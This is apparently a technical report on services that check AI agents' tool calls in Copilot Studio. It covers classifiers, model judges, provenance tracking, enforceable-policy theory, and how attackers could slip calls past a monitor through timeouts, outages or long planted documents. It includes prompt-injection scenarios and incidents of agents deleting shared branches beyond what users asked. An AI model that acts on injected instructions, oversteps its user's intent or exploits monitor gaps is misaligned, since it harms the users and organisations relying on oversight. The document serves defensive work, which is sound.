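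A company can avoid sending the data to another security vendor by running its own decision service. It could also build a service that removes sensitive fields from each request and forwards the rest to a vendor, if the vendor accepts requests in that form. Either option gives the company more control over its data, but requires it to maintain a service that responds within a second. Removing fields also limits what the vendor can check. If the company removes the result of the customer lookup, for example, the vendor can no longer tell that the hacker's address didn't come from that lookup.

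## How does the service decide, and how often is it right?

A decision service can apply fixed rules to a tool call, run a trained classifier over the text around it, or use a language model to judge the action. Rules are fast and predictable, but they catch only what somebody anticipated. Classifiers are also fast, and in independent tests their accuracy ranged from good to nearly worthless. Language models can judge the widest range of actions, but they may need more than the one second that Copilot Studio allows. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Zenity and Palo Alto Networks don't publish error rates for their Copilot Studio checks, so customers have to measure them.

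### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares the tool's name or input values with a condition somebody wrote in advance. For the email to John Doe, a company could block every message to evil.com, or every message with a blind copy. The comparison takes almost no time. In the research system *Agent-Sentry* (2026), deterministic checks add at most a few milliseconds per call, even though they also use a record of where values came from.

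Rules always give the same decision for the same call, and the security team can explain why. But a rule against evil.com misses an attacker who registers a new domain, and a rule against blind copies also blocks an employee who wants to blind-copy a colleague.

Rules based on tool names work best when each tool does one thing, and are much weaker for tools that run code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that replaces most permission prompts in its coding agent. When a user turns the check on, Anthropic drops any existing rule that always allows Python or other script interpreters, because that rule would let the agent run almost anything unchecked.

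Even the full text of a command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A rule, classifier or model judge that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

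Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool with hidden destructive code, and a harmless version of each. Under six existing approval systems, the harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox and gives a model a report of what changed. With Caper, the harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and 1.0% of the harmless versions were blocked. A webhook service can't do the same because it doesn't have the tool or its credentials. A sandbox also can't undo an email that has been sent.

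A rule can also fail because of the response the administrator chose. CrowdStrike lets customers write rules that change data instead of blocking it. Copilot Studio can't accept a changed input, so for its agents these rules only report the problem and allow the original call.

### Classifiers for injected text

An injection classifier is a small language model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the service flags anything above a chosen threshold. A webhook service could run one on the user's message, the recent chat and earlier tool outputs. Speed is rarely a problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median latency of 14.3 milliseconds for a compact guard model, in its developers' own test.

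A classifier can catch a planted instruction regardless of which tool the agent uses next. It doesn't help when the agent makes a mistake on its own, because there is no hostile text to find.

In the most relevant independent test, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the outputs of agents' tools in two simulated benchmarks. AgentDojo includes office, banking and travel tasks, and τ-bench covers retail and airline customer service. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls with no attack present, so any alarm was false. This produced 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted instructions in the data and replayed the calls.

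A detector can catch more attacks if its users accept more false alarms. To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts, then counted the injections it caught. The comparison also included BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. Five of the detectors show how much the results varied:

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged at default setting (AgentDojo / τ-bench) | Injections caught at 1% false alarms (AgentDojo / τ-bench / BIPIA) |
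|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% / 52.7% / 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% / 10.1% / 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 72.2% / 15.2% / 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% / 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% / 100.0% / 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those instructions no more often than ones absent from its training data. Horizon-Labs's training data had no detectable overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it consisted of documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works best on text with the same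 form as its training data.

A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is also a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message that said only "Password updated." At its default setting, it would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks. That is about twice its rate for single outputs, because most tasks use several tools and one alarm stops a task.

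Liu didn't test closed commercial services, so these results don't directly measure the performance of Defender or its competitors. The tests used simulated tool outputs, which are less messy than real ones. The attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector would lower all the detection rates.

### Asking a language model to judge

The service can also give a language model a written policy, the proposed call and some context, and ask it whether to allow the action. This can catch problems that involve no attacker. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. A classifier would find no injection, and a rule against deleting shared branches would also block users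 who had clearly asked to delete them.

Anthropic's judge allows or blocks an action before it runs, as a webhook service would, but it is built into Claude Code. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For most other actions, a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer without giving reasons. If the answer is to block, the model reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning and can change the verdict. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the check runs by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

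The second look greatly reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. False alarms fell from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but with only 52 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

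In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the prompt that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

A harder test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and gave much worse results. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The fixed rules had allowed some of the missed actions before the judge could examine them, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the actions that reached the judge. This is a second-hand account, and another Claude model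 produced the correct answers, which humans verified. Still, it shows how much a miss rate depends on how ambiguous the test cases are.

Anthropic's tests also give some evidence about how much context a judge should receive. Its judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, which could contain a persuasive excuse or an injected instruction. Adding the explanations and outputs made the judge worse at catching actions that went too far. When the judge saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. A webhook service could copy Anthropic's design by ignoring the orchestrator's stated reason and the earlier tool outputs. This design would work less well for the finance agent, whose only "user message" may be the attacker's email.

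Newer models judge tool calls much better than older ones, at least on some tests. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which a model judges single tool calls before they run. On the AgentDojo part, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls, but its overall accuracy was only 55.7%, which means it also flagged about 62% of the 868 harmless ones. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 93.9% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on the same part, but only 68.8% on the part that tests harmful user requests.

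Zheng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for this job, which scored 95.7% and 73.8% on the two parts. When it guarded agents in two simulated environments, it reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 2.8 percentage points.

A small judge model is attractive because large ones can be too slow. In *Agent-Sentry*, a model judge took an average of 1.2 seconds per call on two high-end graphics processors. *NEXUS* (2026) measured about the same time for GPT-4o and 0.205 milliseconds for its own structured monitor, which was less accurate. If a verdict took 1.2 seconds, Copilot Studio's default setting would let the tool run before the verdict arrived.

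*Agent-Sentry* sends only 3.1% of decisions to the judge, which reduces the average delay to 0.073 seconds for a typical agent run. That average would be misleading for a webhook service, because each doubtful call goes to the judge and still takes 1.2 seconds. A judge that gives a one-word answer should be faster, but Anthropic doesn't publish response times for its own judge.

Judges can also fail to produce a readable answer. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether models would allow an action when the user had permission and block the same action when the user didn't. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for a decision with supporting findings, 117 to 124 of its 160 replies in each run contained no usable decision. The test system blocked those actions, which made the judge look safer than it was. If a webhook service returned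 an error in these cases, Copilot Studio would run the actions under its default setting. Forcing the model into a fixed output format solved the problem, although some decisions were still wrong.

Adding another judge doesn't necessarily help. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests for which an access-control engine had supplied the correct answer. A larger Qwen model wrongly approved one request. Requiring approval from a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, removed that error but blocked 171 legitimate requests. A company that required approval from two security vendors could have the same problem. When the permissions already exist in a form that software can read, as they did here, it would be better to use the access-control engine.

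### Microsoft's three scenarios

Microsoft doesn't say how Defender combines these methods. Cohen mentions blocking "a known prompt injection pattern", which sounds like text detection, while the Defender researchers' talk of intent and destination suggests a judgement about the action itself. Their three scenarios, from January 2026, show Defender stopping attacks at different points:

| Scenario | When Defender blocks | Evidence available by then |
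|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an invoice email | Before the agent searches its knowledge source | The email, the search terms and the results of earlier steps |
| Altered SharePoint document | Before the agent sends an email, but after it has read transactions.pdf | The recipient's address, the email's contents and probably the altered document |
| Probing of a public chatbot | Before any tool call that results from the probing | The attacker's earlier questions and the proposed call |

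Microsoft lists the evidence only for the invoice case. The entries for the other two follow from what the webhook request can contain.

In the invoice case, a simple rule wouldn't help, but a classifier might flag the instructions in the email, and a judge might flag the search as unrelated to an invoice. Either flag would come in time to stop the agent from reading anything sensitive.

In the SharePoint case, the hidden instructions were presumably among the earlier tool outputs when the agent asked to open transactions.pdf. Microsoft doesn't explain why Defender didn't act until the email. Perhaps opening a file looked normal, but sending its contents to a suspicious domain did not. The researchers credit Microsoft Threat Intelligence with the detection, so the domain may already have been on a list of known threats, in which case an email to a new domain might have got through.

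In the chatbot case, each call can look normal on its own, and the evidence is in the series of questions. False alarms are likely, because a real customer might also ask a chatbot what it can do and what information it has.

These illustrations give no detection rate. All three end with a successful block, and none includes a legitimate action that Defender had to allow. A service that blocked every tool call would also have stopped all three attacks.

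### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate service can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare compared with normal work. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. The service catches 90% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

| | Malicious calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | about 500 |
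| Allowed | 1 | about 99,490 |

Only 9 of about 509 blocks are correct, or under 2%. Catching all ten malicious calls would barely change that share. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving 9 correct blocks and about 10 mistaken ones.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on the number of attacks, which is an assumption in this example. If 1,000 of the 100,000 calls were malicious, about 65% of blocks would be correct. The 0.5% false-alarm rate is realistic for a good system, since Anthropic measured 0.4% for its own, but many of the detectors Liu tested did far worse at their default settings.

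Small tests can't show that a service is accurate enough. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a test of fast guard models, several models raised no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts. The 95% confidence interval for their false-alarm rate extends to 2.9%, which would mean about 2,900 wrongly blocked calls a day in the example. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need to test about 30,000 harmless calls and get no false alarms.

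How much a mistake matters depends on what the agent does next. Claude Code's agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system asks the user to step in. In Copilot Studio, the agent probably stops after a block, so a false alarm can make the whole request fail. Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may turn a guardrail off or grant broader permissions.

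This is why vendors advise customers to start in audit mode, in which the service records what it would have blocked but lets every action run. Microsoft recommends this for Defender's check on agents that run on users' machines, so that customers can test its accuracy before turning on blocking. CrowdStrike similarly recommends starting with monitoring policies and report actions for Copilot Studio agents. Microsoft's setup instructions for Defender's Copilot Studio check, however, describe only blocking. A company with its own decision service can create an audit mode by always returning "allow" and recording the real verdict.

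In the example, one day in audit mode would give the security team about 509 flagged calls to review without interrupting 500 pieces of legitimate work. Many of the false alarms would probably share a cause, such as a tool whose confirmation message the classifier always flags. Fixing a few such causes could remove a large share of the false alarms before the company turns on blocking.

However, all ten malicious calls would also run, and the one the service missed wouldn't be among the flagged calls. Microsoft suggests using Copilot Studio's audit logs to evaluate an outside service, but the logs record only the service's decisions, so somebody still has to work out whether each one was right.

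To measure misses, a company has to plant test attacks in the emails, documents and records that its own agents read. It needs many of them, because a service that catches nine of ten test attacks could still have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

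## Which security rules can a call-by-call check enforce?

Even a decision service that checked every tool call without error could enforce only rules whose violation shows at a definite point in a single run of the agent. For example, it could stop an agent from sending email after reading a salary file. It couldn't guarantee that an email reveals nothing about the file, or that the agent finishes a job it has started.

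### What a monitor can do by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can keep a record of everything the program has done, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. The same limits apply to a webhook service, where each step is a tool call.

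In brief notation, let σ be a run, meaning the sequence of steps a program takes, and let p(σ) be the monitor's test of whether that run is acceptable. The monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

- The program obeys the rule exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ that it can produce. The monitor can therefore judge each run on its own.
- If p(τ) is false for an unfinished run τ, it is also false for every continuation of τ. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step repairs it.
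- If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*. The violation has to show after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. "Never email evil.com" is one, and so is "make at most three payments per conversation", although the second requires the monitor to count payments.

A rule that something must happen usually fails the second condition. Suppose the finance agent must send a confirmation email for every invoice it records. If it records an invoice and stops, it has broken the rule, but sending the email later would correct this. When the agent proposes the database entry, the service can't determine whether the email will follow, and blocking calls can't make the agent send it.

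Adding a ten-minute deadline would turn this into a safety property, because a violation would then occur at a definite time. The service still couldn't enforce it, since it can't stop time from passing. Schneider gives a similar example about waiting times, which is why he concludes that monitors can enforce *at most* the safety properties.

Rules about information flow generally fail the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then emails someone "The budget is fine." Whether this reveals anything about the salaries depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different. A rule against revealing anything about them requires the agent to send the same email whatever the file contains, but a monitor sees only the email sent for the file's actual contents. Sending no email could also reveal something, if the agent writes only when the company is within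 its budget.

When a monitor can't check a rule, it can enforce a stricter one that it can check. If the agent may never send email after reading the file, no later email can leak the contents, but the monitor also blocks harmless emails. Schneider notes that, in the extreme case, the stricter rule permits no runs at all.

### What if the monitor could change the actions?

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors with more options than stopping the program. They modelled each one as an automaton, a machine that moves between states according to fixed rules:

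| Monitor | Can stop the program | Can drop one action and let the program continue | Can add actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Yes | No | No |
| Suppression automaton | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insertion automaton | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edit automaton | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An edit automaton could enforce the finance agent's confirmation rule by holding back the database entry until the agent proposed the confirmation email, then carrying out both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can test on single runs, by holding actions back until they form an acceptable sequence. It cannot enforce rules about information flow, because checking them requires comparing several runs.

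However, an agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. In the email to John Doe, the agent couldn't fill in the recipient until the lookup returned his address, so a monitor that held back the lookup would have waited forever. If the monitor has to release each acceptable action before it receives the next one, all four kinds of automaton can enforce exactly the safety properties. The proof assumes that the program might attempt any actions in any order, which fairly describes an agent whose model writes the plan as it goes along.

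A Copilot Studio webhook can't add or replace actions. It behaves like a truncation automaton if the agent stops after a block, as the agent probably does, and like a suppression automaton if the agent skips the blocked tool and continues. If the agent needs the result of each step before taking the next, the webhook can enforce the same rules in both cases.

### A salary file and an email

Consider a personnel agent that answers managers' questions about pay and arranges interviews with job candidates. It needs access to the salary file for the first task and permission to email outside addresses for the second. A service could apply one of three rules:

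- **Single calls:** the agent may read the salary file, and it may email outside addresses.
- **Memory:** the agent may not email an outside address once it has read the salary file.
- **Provenance:** the agent may not email an outside address anything that came from the salary file.

Provenance is the record of where a value came from. The three rules give different verdicts on the email:

| What the agent does | Single calls | Memory | Provenance |
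|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the salary file, then emails a summary of it to an outside address | Allow | Block | Block |
| Reads the salary file, then emails a candidate an interview time | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Emails a candidate an interview time, then reads the salary file | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The single-call rule misses the leak because each step is part of the agent's normal work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, because most existing defences apply rules to single calls or prompts, while a planted instruction can steer an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that are each ordinary on their own.

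The memory rule is almost identical to the example "No Send after FileRead" in Schneider's paper. The monitor needs only two states, "file not read" and "file read". Basin et al. (2012) likewise say that a monitor can enforce access rules based on a program's history. Recent agent research uses more elaborate versions. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the monitor tracks which tools the agent may still use, and removes some of them when the agent reads untrusted content. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule against uploading a file that the agent copied from a sensitive one and hasn't rewritten since.

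How well a memory rule works depends on how it defines "email" and "read". If the personnel agent can also post to Slack or share a document with an outsider, the rule has to cover those tools too. A general command-line tool makes this harder, because one command can copy, rename and send a file. *Tether*'s version of the upload rule for such a tool has to work from the text of each command, and only approximates the original rule.

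The provenance rule gives the best verdicts in the table, but it is also the hardest to apply. A service can easily recognise an account number that the agent copied from a file. A summary such as "engineers earn about £70,000 on average" is harder to recognise because it combines many salaries and may contain no figure that appears in the file. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the model's input shaped such a sentence.

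The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading the file as if it came from the file. This would catch the summary but also block the interview email, so the provenance rule would give the same verdicts as the memory rule. A service can do better only if it has more information about the task, the source of each value or how data moved between tools.

### Adding the task and the source of each value

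Three research systems from 2026 supply some of this information. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts with the user's task and derives the smallest set of tools and resources the task needs. If a manager asks the personnel agent to arrange an interview, the salary file is outside that set, so ActGov would block the agent from opening it. Blocking the file is better than catching the email afterwards, but it doesn't help if one task requires both the file and the email.

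Within the task's limits, ActGov applies further fixed rules to a short record of each call. Ordinary code fills in simple entries, such as whether an earlier step still requires the user's approval. For entries that require interpretation, such as whether an input came from an untrusted source, a language model chooses from a fixed list of values. An attacker can't influence the rules themselves, but might still mislead the model that fills in part of the record.

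Before deployment, a program called Z3 searches for any combination of record values that would break any of the stated security requirements. If it finds none, the rules meet those requirements for every possible record. This doesn't show that the model will fill in the records correctly or that the stated requirements are correct and complete. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a related design, notes that a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.

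*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives the agent a separate permission for each approved action instead of standing access. Each permission is a signed capability token that names the agent, session, action and resource, and expires after a short time or a set number of calls. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The tool's gateway refuses any call without a valid token.

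AgentCap also checks the source of inputs that the policy's author marks as sensitive. If a payment's recipient is marked, AgentCap rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content, but accepts the same account number if the user also gave it. This works well for values such as addresses and account numbers, which have to stay intact to be useful to an attacker.

For the salary file, the more relevant feature is a ban on combinations. An administrator can forbid the agent from holding permission both to read sensitive data and to contact outsiders in the same session. This works much like the memory rule and interferes with the interview email in the same way. It may also leave a gap. If an expired token no longer counts, the agent could email an outsider after its permission to read the file had run out, while the file's contents were still in the model's context.

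*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents ARM, which keeps a graph of the agent's calls, their results and the later calls that used those results. Each result has a trust level, and a call inherits the lowest level among all its sources. If an untrusted email passes through a formatting tool and ends up in a new message, the new message is still untrusted. ARM can also give different levels to parts of one result, for example by trusting the name in a contact record but not the address. A refusal can reveal information, such as the existence of a protected file, so ARM also treats a blocked call as a possible influence on the next call.

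Tracking untrusted sources can also block legitimate work. The finance agent takes the address for each confirmation from an outside email, so a strict rule would block every confirmation. If the company exempted the sender's address, an attacker who sent an invoice could again receive the agent's reply. The service would then have to stop the unrelated knowledge search or check the reply's contents.

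### What the evaluations found

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks. They used half of the attack cases to develop the rules and the other half to test them. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a benchmark of harmful actions and data theft. They wrote their rules from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and froze them before the test.

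| System and agent model | Benchmark | Successful attacks, without → with the system | Fall in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0% | 12.3 points |
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0.7% | 16.7 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points |
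| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 5.9 points |

ActGov performed similarly against attacks with three other models, but its effect on task completion varied. On AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash completed as many tasks with ActGov as without it when there was no attack. Readers can't tell from the table which system is better, because the teams used different models and test cases, and far more attacks succeeded against AgentCap's unprotected agents than against ActGov's.

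Both systems benefited from rules written for the benchmark they were tested on. When Zhang and colleagues used their AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under the rules written for AgentDyn. When they used the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4% instead of 75.5%. A company that connected a new tool could face the same problem until someone extended the rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't test their rules on unfamiliar tools, and they ran each test only once.

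In some of the attacks that got past AgentCap with GPT-4o, the attacker wanted a text answer, so there was no harmful tool call to block. In others, the attacker controlled an input that nobody had marked as sensitive, or supplied a value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Better labels could fix the last two problems. No attacks succeeded against the agents with GPT-5.4 under the same rules, which suggests that part of the protection came from the model.

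Checking a value's provenance can be less restrictive than checking it against a list of approved values. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, which has a model write rules for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 78.4% of AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent, whose rules often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. Zhang and colleagues also found that Progent blocked too much on AgentDyn. But on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed 81.6% of tasks under Progent and 75.5% under ActGov, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded under Progent.

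There is much less evidence for ARM. Chinaei built three attacks by hand, each designed so that blocking it would require one feature of the graph: the record of refusals, the trail through several tools, or separate trust levels within one result. ARM blocked all three, while a deliberately simple comparison system, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the agent's history, allowed them. The test shows that the features work as intended, but it did not measure how often ARM would block normal work, and it included no benchmark run with a live model.

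### Could a webhook service do the same?

A webhook service could support ordinary memory rules fairly well by keeping its own history of each conversation. To be safe, it should record the salary file as read as soon as it approves the call, since it doesn't receive an immediate report of whether the tool ran. The research systems need more than this:

| Information | Does the webhook provide it? |
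|---|---|
| The user's task | Usually, but it is unclear what the field contains when an email starts the agent |
| Earlier calls and their inputs | The service can store them itself |
| The result of every call | Only recent results, sent with a later request, in an optional field |
| The source of each input value | No |
| A declared purpose from a fixed list | No, only the orchestrator's free-text reason |

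ActGov would be the easiest to adapt because it can work from the task, the history and the proposed call. But its language model would have to fill in the record within the one-second limit, and a rule that required a person's approval would have to block the call instead.

AgentCap would lose more because the webhook reply can't carry a token to the tool, which means the tool's own gateway couldn't check for one. The service could still apply AgentCap's rules about sources and combinations, using whatever earlier results Copilot Studio had sent. To replace the declared purpose, the company could add a "purpose" input to its own tools. The model would fill this in, as it does in AgentCap, which doesn't treat the declared purpose as proof of good intent.

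ARM is the worst fit because it needs a report after each successful call and a list of the data each new call uses, and the webhook supplies neither. A service could guess which data a call uses by searching for matching text, but this would find a copied email address and miss the summary of the salary file. ARM is fast enough, since Chinaei measured less than a millisecond per decision.

Any record organised by conversation also fails to track data from one conversation to another. The personnel agent could save a pay summary to an ordinary document in one conversation and email that document in another, where the service has no record that the salary file was the source. To catch this, the service would need labels that stay with the document. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking across sessions and in an agent's long-term memory to future work.

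## What happens when the service is slow, down or switched off?

By default, Copilot Studio still runs the tool if the decision service takes longer than a second or returns an error. An administrator can choose to block the tool instead, although Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether this setting covers late answers. Under the default, if somebody breaks the connection by mistake, every call can run unchecked until somebody notices.

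### The error setting

A Power Platform administrator chooses what happens on an error under "Set error behavior" in the form that connects the service. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". A system fails open if it lets an action run without a decision, and fails closed if it stops the action.

Microsoft says the setting covers both late answers and errors. But in a note on the same page, it says that an agent without a decision after one second "proceeds to allow the tool to execute as planned". It also tells developers that a late reply is treated as "allow", and neither passage mentions the setting. If both passages are literally true, a company that chose to block would still have its agents run the tool after every timeout.

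The passages are probably out of date. Microsoft's launch post and Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) both gave approval as the only outcome of a timeout. According to CrowdStrike's more recent setup guide, if no response arrives within one second, Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator selected, so Microsoft may have added the choice later.

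CrowdStrike doesn't run the orchestrator, so a customer who depends on blocking should test whether it still works when the decision service times out. The customer could build a small decision service that passes the setup test but waits two seconds before answering any tool call. If a harmless tool still runs in an environment set to block, the setting doesn't cover timeouts.

The setting applies to a whole environment, so an administrator can't make payments fail closed and product searches fail open within it. A company that writes its own service can partly solve this with a timer. If its model judge hasn't finished after 800 milliseconds, the service could answer "block" for a payment and "allow" for a search. The timer helps when the judge is slow, but not when the whole service is down.

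### The cost of a 1% timeout rate

If each check has a 1% chance of timing out, independently of the others, a plan with eight tool calls has a 7.7% chance of at least one timeout (1 − 0.99^8). For a plan with twenty calls, the chance is 18%. If only one check in a thousand times out, the chance for eight calls falls to 0.8%.

An environment that fails open runs the affected call unchecked, while one that fails closed stops even a harmless plan, possibly after the agent has done half the work.

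In the earlier example, a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the service catches 90% of the malicious ones. If the service fails open, about 1,000 calls a day run unchecked, but on average 0.1 of them is malicious, so the service catches 8.91 malicious calls a day instead of 9. If the service fails closed and every plan has eight calls, timeouts stop about 970 of the 12,500 daily plans. Failing open looks much better on these numbers.

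However, the calculation assumes that attackers can't exploit timeouts. An attacker may need only one particular call to run unchecked, such as the email that carries the data out. Each attempt has only a 1% chance of the check timing out, but the finance agent reads every message in its invoice mailbox. If the attacker sent 100 hostile invoices and each led the agent to try the same email, there would be a 63% chance of at least one check timing out. Blocked attempts should raise alerts, so the security team might stop the attacker first.

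An attacker might also be able to make timeouts more likely by planting a very long document. The request can include earlier tool outputs, so the document's text could slow a classifier or a model judge. Microsoft's request format specifies no maximum size, so long inputs are worth including in a company's own tests.

Checks also add delay when they succeed. The agent waits for each answer before it runs the tool, so eight checks of 300 milliseconds each add 2.4 seconds. That delay would matter more in a live chat than in overnight invoice processing. A service that averages 300 milliseconds may still take more than a second for one call in a hundred.

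### Outages

Real timeouts often come together, because an overloaded server or a broken network affects every call at once. Suppose the service is down for 14.4 minutes a day, which is 1% of the time, and otherwise always answers. If each plan takes only a few seconds, the effect is quite different:

| | Independent timeouts | One outage |
|---|---|---|
| Average unanswered checks per plan | 0.08 | 0.08 |
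| Plans with at least one unanswered check | 7.7% | About 1% |
| Plans with all eight checks unanswered | Almost none | About 1% |

For a company that fails open, the outage is more dangerous than the average suggests. If timeouts are independent, a service that misses the finance agent's search for sensitive information could still block the email that follows. During an outage, the whole attack runs unchecked. If the service accepts connections but never answers, users also wait up to eight seconds per plan without getting any protection.

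For a company that fails closed, the outage stops fewer plans over the day than independent timeouts would, but it stops all agents in the environment that need a tool. Retrying doesn't help until the service recovers, whereas a user who retried after an independent timeout would have a 92% chance of success.

An attacker could wait for an outage or try to cause one by flooding the service with traffic. The service can reject requests without a valid token, but it still has to receive them. If the company has set the check to fail open, taking the service offline removes the check. If the check fails closed, the attacker can only stop the agents from working, which may still be expensive.

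### The same choice in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of servers called a cluster, has a similar check. Before it creates or changes something in the cluster, it can call an outside service, known as an admission webhook, which can reject the request. Its defaults, given in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, are more cautious:

| | Copilot Studio | Kubernetes |
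|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 second | 10 seconds by default, adjustable from 1 to 30 |
| Default when no answer arrives | Allow | Reject (`failurePolicy: Fail`) |
| Alternative | "Block the query" | Allow (`failurePolicy: Ignore`) |
| Where the choice applies | A whole environment | Each webhook separately |

Microsoft has a good reason for the shorter limit, since few people would wait 10 seconds for each of eight tools. But with a shorter limit, more answers arrive too late, so the choice between failing open and failing closed matters more.

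Kubernetes (2022) points out that failing closed stops attackers from bypassing a check by disabling it, but can disrupt the cluster. It suggests failing closed for critical checks and open for less important ones. A Copilot Studio customer could similarly put agents that handle money or email outsiders in an environment that fails closed, and agents that only search public documents in one that fails open. *Control 1.8*, the community guide for financial firms, recommends failing open only for personal productivity agents.

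Failing closed can also prevent a repair. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that rejects the restart of its own server. A company could create the same problem by relying on a Copilot Studio agent to restart the decision service. If the service failed, the orchestrator would block the agent that was supposed to restart it. The company should put that agent in a different environment or have a person restart the service.

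Kubernetes also lets administrators write a "breakglass" rule that allows approved users to skip one webhook in an emergency. Microsoft's setup instructions don't include such a narrow exemption, so an administrator would have to change the error setting or disconnect the service for the whole environment.

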